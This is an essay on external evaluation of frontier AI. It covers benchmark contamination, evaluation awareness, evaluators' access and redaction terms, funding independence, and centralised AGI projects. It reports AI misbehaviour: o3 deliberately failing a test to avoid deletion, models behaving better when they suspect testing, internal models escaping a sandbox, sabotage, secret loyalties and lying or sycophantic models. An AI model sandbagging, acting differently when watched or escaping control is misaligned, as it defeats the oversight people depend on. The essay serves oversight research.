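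OpenAI also shows why one fixed procedure isn't enough for every purpose. To compare two models fairly, a tester should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and use either the same harness or the same fixed set of harnesses. To find out how dangerous a model could be, the tester should use the strongest setup that a capable attacker might build, which may differ between models. A standard could require both scores, but it shouldn't allow a company to cite the lower, comparable score as evidence that its model is safe.

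OpenAI's playbook gives generally good advice, though it is a company's guidance on how others should test its own models. OpenAI asks testers to run its models at least once with Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because customers use Codex, but testers also need the freedom to choose other tools. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for harmful tendencies, and those tests may be the hardest to standardise. AEF-1, the auditors' standard, doesn't fill this gap because it covers only the terms of an evaluation, not its content.

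Governments have agreed on some basics. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports on a network of ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. They agree that testers should state their objectives, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, estimate uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They haven't settled what to test first, how much to publish or how flexible a report template should be. The agreement is useful, but two institutes could follow all of it and still produce scores that can't be compared.

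### How tests wear out

A test can become less reliable once its questions are published, because the answers may end up in a model's training data, or a model that can browse the web may find them during the test. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly. If it gets half of the other 80 right, it scores 60 per cent overall but only 50 per cent on unfamiliar questions, and nobody can tell from the total alone that it is inflated.

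Developers can get a similar effect without using the actual questions. Manheim notes that they often train on similar material to improve results on known tests. This may make a model better at the subject, or only at that style of question.

Tests also become too easy. El Filali and Bedar write that a benchmark that once would have been useful for years may now last only months. They cite advice that the best models should score between 0.1 and 10 per cent when a new benchmark appears, to leave room for improvement. That suits researchers who want to measure progress, but it is less suitable for the public, who may want to know whether a chatbot gets basic medical questions right almost every time. A test that every model passes can no longer rank them, but it can still show when a new version has become worse.

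SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty grading can ruin a respected test. It consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one when its fix passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, and human reviewers removed problems that seemed unfair. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

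These two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they don't simply cancel out. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may be evidence of memory instead of skill. If the checks for 10 of 100 problems require a detail that is missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name, a skilled programmer who had never seen the answers would fail nearly all of those 10 and score at most about 90. A model that scored 97 would probably have remembered the published solutions.

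OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use to judge its products, so its decision to abandon one deserves some scrutiny. Outsiders could examine this decision because the benchmark's problems and checks were public. If the benchmark had been secret, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's explanation.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. O'Brien distinguishes its effects on two kinds of evaluation. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of its tendencies, such as whether it deceives users, it might behave better than usual.

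In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then gave enough wrong ones to fail. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks ability. The researchers had given o3 a reason to do badly, so the experiment doesn't show how often models fail on purpose in ordinary tests.

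Models now seem to recognise tests very often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AISI reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of a model's tendencies.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without being sure of it or changing its behaviour. How often it suspects a test during real work would also matter. If it did so 96 per cent of the time there too, it would be bad at telling tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it hardly ever suspected a test during real work, the tests would mostly show how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

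A public score could understate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. In an invented example, a tester runs a model through 1,000 scenarios, and the model detects signs of a test in 960 of them. It misbehaves in 1 of those 960 and in 8 of the other 40. The published rate is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 per cent, but the rate in the other 40 scenarios is 20 per cent, which may be a better guide to how the model behaves with customers. A tester should report both rates and state how few scenarios the higher one is based on.

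Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal whether it suspects it is being tested. O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change the result. OpenAI's playbook describes tests in which Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead to retraining or stop its release. The model showed signs of suspecting an alignment evaluation in 52 per cent of the samples, but it still answered the questions correctly.

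When a model can tell that it is being tested, some scores become much less reliable than others. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, so when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network on every run, that was strong evidence of its hacking ability, whether or not it suspected a test. A low hacking score is weaker evidence that a model can't hack, and a clean record on deception is weaker evidence still that it won't deceive. Tests of factual accuracy should be less affected, since a model has little obvious reason to give the right polling date only to testers. Much of what the public wants to know about everyday products is therefore easier to measure than what governments want to know about catastrophic risks.

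*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticises benchmark-based oversight because benchmarks don't capture how models "perform for the test", and calls for oversight through inquiry instead. Some inquiry is necessary when a model may behave better in tests than in use. But giving up common tests would remove the easiest way for outsiders to compare companies, so it makes more sense to use inquiry to check what the scores mean.

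### Why access is not evidence

Evaluation awareness strengthens the auditors' case for deep access, as Apollo Research (2026) argues, but access alone doesn't solve the problem.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluations produce useful results, now that key companies have committed to allowing them. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still produce little evidence if the methods couldn't have detected a problem.

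Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has tried to sabotage the company's work. They search its records and find nothing. If their method would catch sabotage 90 per cent of the time, and never raises false alarms, the clean result cuts the chance to about 2 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.10)/(0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 0.024

If the method would catch sabotage only 10 per cent of the time, the same result lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. The evaluators had the same access and reported the same finding in both cases, but the finding is strong evidence in the first case and hardly any in the second.

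Evaluators can estimate how well their method detects sabotage by hiding known examples among the records and counting how many it finds. That number would be more useful to the public than a statement that the evaluators had "full access". The planted examples have to resemble real sabotage, which is difficult if nobody has seen a capable model attempt it.

This problem will probably get worse as models do longer jobs with less supervision. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a workshop that many existing methods are badly suited to AI agents, which act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. More access to an agent gives evaluators more records, but they still need a way to judge whether thousands of individually harmless steps were harmful in combination.

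### Public questions and secret ones

Fixed public tests suit open testing best because anyone can repeat them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for public, standardised testing tools because AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to check them. Taylor, who runs an AI company and set up the American government's testing centre, also wants the tools to include formal checks of a system's reasoning. Such checks have worked well for mathematical proofs but would be much harder to apply to a claim such as "this chatbot gives safe advice to parents", which has no precise mathematical definition.

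Secret tests are harder to game, and OpenAI's playbook advises testers to prefer private or newly written tasks where possible. But the public then has to trust whoever keeps the questions. A secret test may contain as many faulty questions as SWE-bench Verified did, and far fewer people would be able to notice them.

Keeping the questions secret from the developer is also difficult, because the developer may be able to record questions that a tester sends to a model on its computers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that both evaluators and developers need privacy. A contract could forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it complied.

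Leaked test questions do less harm when the test covers nearly everything people care about. If a company had trained its chatbot to answer the public questions from the midterm election study correctly, voters would have benefited. A leak is much more serious when 100 questions represent thousands of others. A model might learn to refuse 100 known requests for help with a weapon and still answer similar requests that weren't in the test.

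A standards taskforce could publish some questions and keep the rest secret, which would also help testers detect leaks. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions of equal difficulty and publishes 500 chosen at random. If a model gets 92 per cent of the public questions right but only 74 per cent of the secret ones, the gap of 18 points is nearly eight times its standard error of 2.3 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the model has probably seen the public questions or trained on very similar ones. Outsiders can rerun the public questions themselves and use the model's score on the secret ones to judge how far to trust the result.

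When a tester replaces its secret questions, it can publish the old ones so that outsiders can check the grading. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would make progress look faster or slower than it was. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions from one year to the next. An AI tester could also reuse a small set of questions that it keeps secret, or run older models on the new test, as METR did when it changed its tasks and software.

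Some old questions would be irresponsible to publish, since a detailed test of knowledge about biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. For those tests, a second institute that the developer doesn't pay could hold the questions, check the grading and say publicly whether it agrees with the result.

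## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

A second institute that checks a secret test helps the public only if it has seen enough to judge the result and is free to disagree with it. These conditions often conflict, because a company will show outsiders more if it can control what they repeat. The best-informed evaluators may therefore be the most restricted in what they can tell the public. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work in their offices, and the terms of those agreements are the best evidence so far of how much companies will accept without a law requiring it.

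### Who does the testing and who pays for it

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. Others ran about 166, or roughly two per system card.

The same outside organisations appeared at one developer after another. Their money came from a small set of charitable, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would explain. Random allocation does produce some concentration. If ten funders made 40 grants at random, the average would be four each, but the busiest funder would probably make about seven.

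Evaluators that apply to the same few funders have a reason, even if they are honest, to study whatever those funders worry about. Several could also shrink at once if one funder lost interest. The researchers could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Their tally also counts a quick benchmark the same as a three-week investigation, and it leaves out any outside test the developer chose not to cite.

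Even a well-funded evaluator can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Brundage and colleagues expect even the most demanding audits to cost only several million dollars a year.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three access levels (ALs), which describe what evaluators receive. These differ from the AI Assurance Levels for audits, which describe how confident an auditor can be.

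| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Dramatic advances, or releases that depend on the result |

At AL1, a tester can put the 500 questions about medicine doses from the earlier test to the model before its release. If the developer also supplies a version without filters, the tester can measure how much of the model's safety comes from the filters. Some black-box testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which helps them tell whether the model is unable to answer or is refusing.

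At AL2, the tester gets a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This makes rare failures much easier to measure. If the model recommends a particular fatal dose once in every 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is. Information about the training data could also show whether the model had already seen the test questions.

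At AL3, the tester can see everything and train the model further. This access would help show whether safety training had removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse, which matters if someone might steal the weights and retrain them.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the EU's code of practice, under which "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. On this reading, a company could release a minor update after showing outsiders very little. That seems proportionate, provided the company doesn't decide alone what counts as minor.

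Evaluators have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days to test a model before its release. With more time, they can rerun tests that gave odd results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. But long evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch.

Developers have good reasons to worry about deep access. Someone who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. A malicious tester could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

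Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and access limited to what each evaluator needs.

### What the companies promised and what they allowed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) quotes this pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No." On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

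Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | Scope | Publication |
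|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments using internal tools | METR's own reports; no veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction and delay |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Findings subject to redaction and delay |
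| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, subject to redaction and delay; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Specialists in the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what evaluators publish, but Anthropic gives METR much broader access than anything OpenAI has announced. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the arrangement with Accenture as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice, and warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten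 such evaluations' independence. Outsiders would need to know how much of that practice's income comes from Anthropic before calling it independent.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. It can also sample versions of the model saved during training and read the records of what OpenAI's monitors caught. The first assessment covers only this run.

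Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and desks.

An evaluator can work in a company's office without getting deep access to its models. Transluce's team will be able to question a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, which would still count as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definitions. The greater benefit of being on site is that the team will see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

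The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, so Transluce could find evidence of a similar danger and have to leave it out of the public report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would have no way to tell whether the committee responded well.

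### Talking to staff

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's contact with its employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

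Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system stopped working for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found proof in the logs. If the logs were outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to answer for rumours in a public report. The rule about approved contacts is harder to defend. It could reveal to OpenAI which employees want to talk, so an engineer with something embarrassing to report might keep quiet.

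Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said these conversations matter because they show evaluators what they have missed. Von Arx also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and help establish best practice.

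That is a fair defence of a cautious start. Slack messages can contain customers' data and private matters, the first companies to try embedded evaluation will make mistakes, and the industry has no agreed standard for embedding. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1, its general standard for outside evaluations, in 2025, and its open letter on embedding evaluators in September 2026. Altman's promise also set a standard, which was what an employee can see, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

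The disagreement had worsened by December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was confining the evaluators to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already considered the terms too restrictive for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definitive result.

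A narrow scope would affect some of Apollo's four claims more than others. Evaluators could learn a good deal about whether one part of training rewarded subversion, but very little about whether a model had ever attempted subversion during internal use, because that depends on records from across the company.

### Redaction and delay

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit may be hard to enforce, because nearly everything that evaluators learn inside a company is non-public, and the company can usually cite confidentiality to remove something embarrassing. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but both are part of OpenAI.

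OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when attackers could exploit a flaw immediately. It makes much less sense when evaluators find that a safety test was badly designed, because publishing that finding gives attackers little help and lets other companies avoid the same mistake. Delays should also have a firm limit, since a long one could hold back a report until customers had moved to the next model.

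### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has worked with METR for longer, and three sets of reviews from 2026 show how the terms can affect what the public learns.

The first concerned Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

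Even if all ten people in a survey agree, a substantial minority of the wider group may disagree. For example, if a company asked ten employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and a quarter of the whole staff believed it could, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that all ten would say no.

METR relied mainly on other evidence, including its own tests, in agreeing that the risk was very low. It published both its original review and a second version covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so outsiders could see which problems METR had found before Anthropic revised its report. If METR had published only the second version, readers might have thought the report was sound from the start.

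The second review concerned misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

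The verdict is less reassuring than it sounds, since a risk that is low because models aren't yet capable enough can rise with the next release, even if the company's safeguards stay the same. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident the methods would detect a higher risk.

The outside evaluators had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would probably have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

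Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR's staff could judge whether the report supported its conclusion but couldn't check its claims against the company's systems.

The third set of reviews, published on 5 November, relied on much deeper access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

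Anthropic had the power to block the lightweight review, but it appeared in full, while the deeper review was published without most of its best evidence. The comparison doesn't prove that deeper access always leads to more redaction, because the reviews covered different subjects and information about faster AI research is unusually valuable to competitors. It does suggest that the absence of a veto is a poor measure of how much the public will learn.

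METR's freedom to state its conclusions still let the public see where it disagreed with Anthropic, despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's findings on faster AI development prompted calls for new regulation.

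METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and described the other redactions that mattered to its conclusions. This is much better than a blacked-out page because readers can tell what kind of evidence is missing. The most useful extra detail is whether the missing evidence was reassuring or alarming. "Redactions affected our conclusions" leaves this open, whereas the October review said that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse.

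### Evidence or a verdict

Like other supporters of auditing, Anthropic argues that it can't publish some information relevant to safety, such as commercially sensitive details of computing power and training. It wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public instead.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Evaluators therefore have to make difficult scientific judgements, which other scientists can check only if they see the evidence behind them.

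Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy and test them.
- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast.
- Readers could tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one.

The third benefit addresses part of the complaint that companies choose their own evaluators. It is hard to tell from a statement like "we examined the model and the risk is low" whether the investigation was good. A lenient evaluator who has to publish the methods and results will find it harder to hide a weak investigation.

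The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions. Cotra wants rivals to learn from the evidence, while Anthropic wants to withhold anything that would speed them up. Both can be right about different material. A method for catching a model that cheats in training should spread as widely as possible, but a method for training a stronger model shouldn't. The difficult cases are facts that would help rivals with both safety and capabilities, such as a measurement of how much AI has sped up a company's research.

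Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. The explanation may be enough for an expert to judge the reasoning, but not to repeat the work.

Evaluators should also aim to find things that the company doesn't know. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But according to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic was late to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological risks. An evaluator who knew only what Anthropic knew would have missed it too.

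### Making evaluators less dependent on developers

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

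The point about authority is the strongest, because it would hold even if METR's staff had no friends in the industry. Anthropic can take away whatever power it has given METR, but a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore more accurate about where the evaluators work than about what powers they have.

Reformers would change who pays the evaluators, who chooses them and what happens after a bad report.

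Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. An evaluator that gets $4 million of its $10 million annual income from one developer, for example, could lose 40 per cent of its income by publishing a harsh report. If that $4 million came from the common fund instead, the developer couldn't cut funding to that evaluator alone.

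Pooling funds doesn't entirely remove the industry's influence. If contributions are voluntary, an angry company can stop paying, and a fund run by the companies could favour evaluators who are lenient with all of them. A compulsory levy and a board without a company majority would prevent most of this.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes further and proposes treating tests of frontier AI as a public good, like a national system of weights and measures. Publicly funded institutes would build and maintain the tests, report regularly, and be legally protected from the interests of the companies they examine. They would also need enough money to pay leading professionals properly. Public funding would suit shared tests particularly well, because no single company has much reason to pay for a test that helps people compare it with its rivals. But it would make evaluators dependent on the government,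 so some private and charitable funding would still be useful.

A developer can constrain outside evaluators even when it doesn't pay them. In its pilot, Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves its staff, decides what further access they get and can request redactions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that if embedding evaluators on such terms becomes normal, evaluation will mainly serve the developers' purposes.

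A separate body could therefore assign evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator who worked for a competitor or posed a security risk, but it would have to give reasons, and the body would decide. Rotating evaluators every few years would limit the friendships Gyges warns about, but it would also remove people who had learned how the company's systems work.

The same body could set a common list of questions. METR is currently studying different things at OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers can't use the results to compare the companies. METR took a more uniform approach in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report, after the companies had approved which non-public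 information it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. Common questions would make the results easier to compare, but a company that approved fewer disclosures than its rivals could still look safer than it was.

Protection from retaliation has to cover more than lawsuits, which the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions already mention. A developer can punish an evaluator quietly by answering requests slowly, offering a worse model next time or not renewing the contract. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators' access and finances to be secure whatever they find. A fixed-term contract that only an outside body could end early would help. The evaluator could also publish a log of its requests and how long the developer took to answer them, much as Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI refused.

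### Keeping both sides' secrets

Better technology could make some conflicts over access easier to resolve. Bucknall and colleagues want privacy for evaluators as well as developers, and argue that existing methods do too little to protect secrets, especially the evaluators'.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could let an evaluator test a model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. The developer would load the model, and the evaluator would load the questions. The enclave would run the test and release only the results they had agreed on, such as the number of dangerous answers. Both sides would first need to check the program that runs inside, since a malicious one could leak the questions or report a false score.

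Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model and later prove that a model with that fingerprint produced a particular score, while keeping the weights secret. Outsiders would still need some assurance that customers were using the same model.

Charnock and colleagues say these tools will probably have to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations. Secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

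Even perfect versions would protect only work that a computer can run as a defined procedure. They would suit a secret set of 500 questions very well, and could let a small university or charity run it without placing staff in a developer's office. They would do little to help an evaluator who needed to ask an engineer why a monitor had stopped working.

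## Competing companies and a central project compared

Outsiders could tell how far OpenAI was restricting its embedded evaluators in November 2026 partly because Anthropic had just given METR much broader access. If a single project did all frontier development, nobody could make that comparison. But the public can control a government project in ways that don't work on a private company, such as voting out the people in charge.

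Politicians and commentators are already debating public ownership of AI companies. In June, Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to the government owning part of the companies. Days later, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed the idea. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued that oligarchs can't be trusted with such a dangerous technology.

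Partial ownership could combine the weaknesses of both systems. The companies would still race each other, while the government would own part of every company it tested and could lose money by publishing a bad result.

### Rivals as watchdogs

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is a research note on whether Western countries (in practice, mostly the United States) should merge their AGI projects or close all but the leading one. Much of it concerns the race with China and model theft, but parts bear directly on accountability.

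Davidson and Hadshar argue that rival developers have the expertise to discover malpractice and a reason to expose it. They worry especially about "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make a model serve its developers or some other small group, for example by giving advice that subtly favours them. Ordinary users would struggle to notice this, but another developer might have the staff and computing power to investigate.

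Suppose each of four rivals has a 20 per cent chance of finding and reporting such a bias. If their chances are independent, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.8⁴). The real figure would probably be lower, because developers use similar methods and tend to miss the same things. They also have access only to the products their rivals sell. Even if they find a bias, they have a reason not to report it if their own models share the fault or if a scandal would bring stricter rules for everyone.

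Davidson and Hadshar also argue that the checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. The project might start with a duty to publish its risk analyses and a ban on political lobbying, but they ask what would stop it from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power. This is a good question, but it applies to companies too. Competition forces companies to sell products that people want, but not to publish bad test results. Making them publish those also takes a rule, which politicians can repeal.

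Finally, a single project would be less independent of the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to work closely with developers in any case, but the president's time is limited, so each project can work more closely with the White House when there are fewer of them. Officials would then find it harder to criticise a project without criticising their own superiors.

The authors call their work a rough research note, and their firmest conclusion is that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. They guess that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They also think that how well a project is designed matters much more than how many projects there are.

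### Would more projects mean more danger?

One reader objected that every project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a model that caused a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 5 per cent with one project and 23 per cent with five. The calculation assumes that one bad model is enough to cause a catastrophe and that good models can't contain it.

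A strong reply to this objection was that one responsible company could show the others how to develop AI safely, which would make them easier to hold accountable. They could no longer claim that a precaution was impractical if a competitor was using it and still making money.

The discussion resumed after OpenAI released o3. The first reader was now more pessimistic about consumer pressure, since several companies had released models that blatantly lied and many people, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. However, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. A respondent, apparently one of the authors, accepted the pessimistic point but doubted that a typical government project would do much better, and guessed that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

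### What a public project would have to answer to

*IV. The Project*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues instead that government control of AGI development is the only sane option, and predicts that the US government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for hundreds of years, whereas AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He adds that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, yet nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

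The comparison with the armed forces is weaker than it looks, because a general who wants to seize power needs thousands of people to obey, and they can refuse. A model secretly loyal to that general might go along with the plan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, warns that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this".

A public project would still face pressure that private companies mostly escape, because voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. But AI can change a lot between elections, and voters also have to judge a president on everything else.

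Congress can question the central project's leaders, send auditors and cut off its funding. It can also question private executives. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in both chambers in December 2026 at which members pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. The main difference is that Congress can't cut off funding to a company that funds itself through sales.

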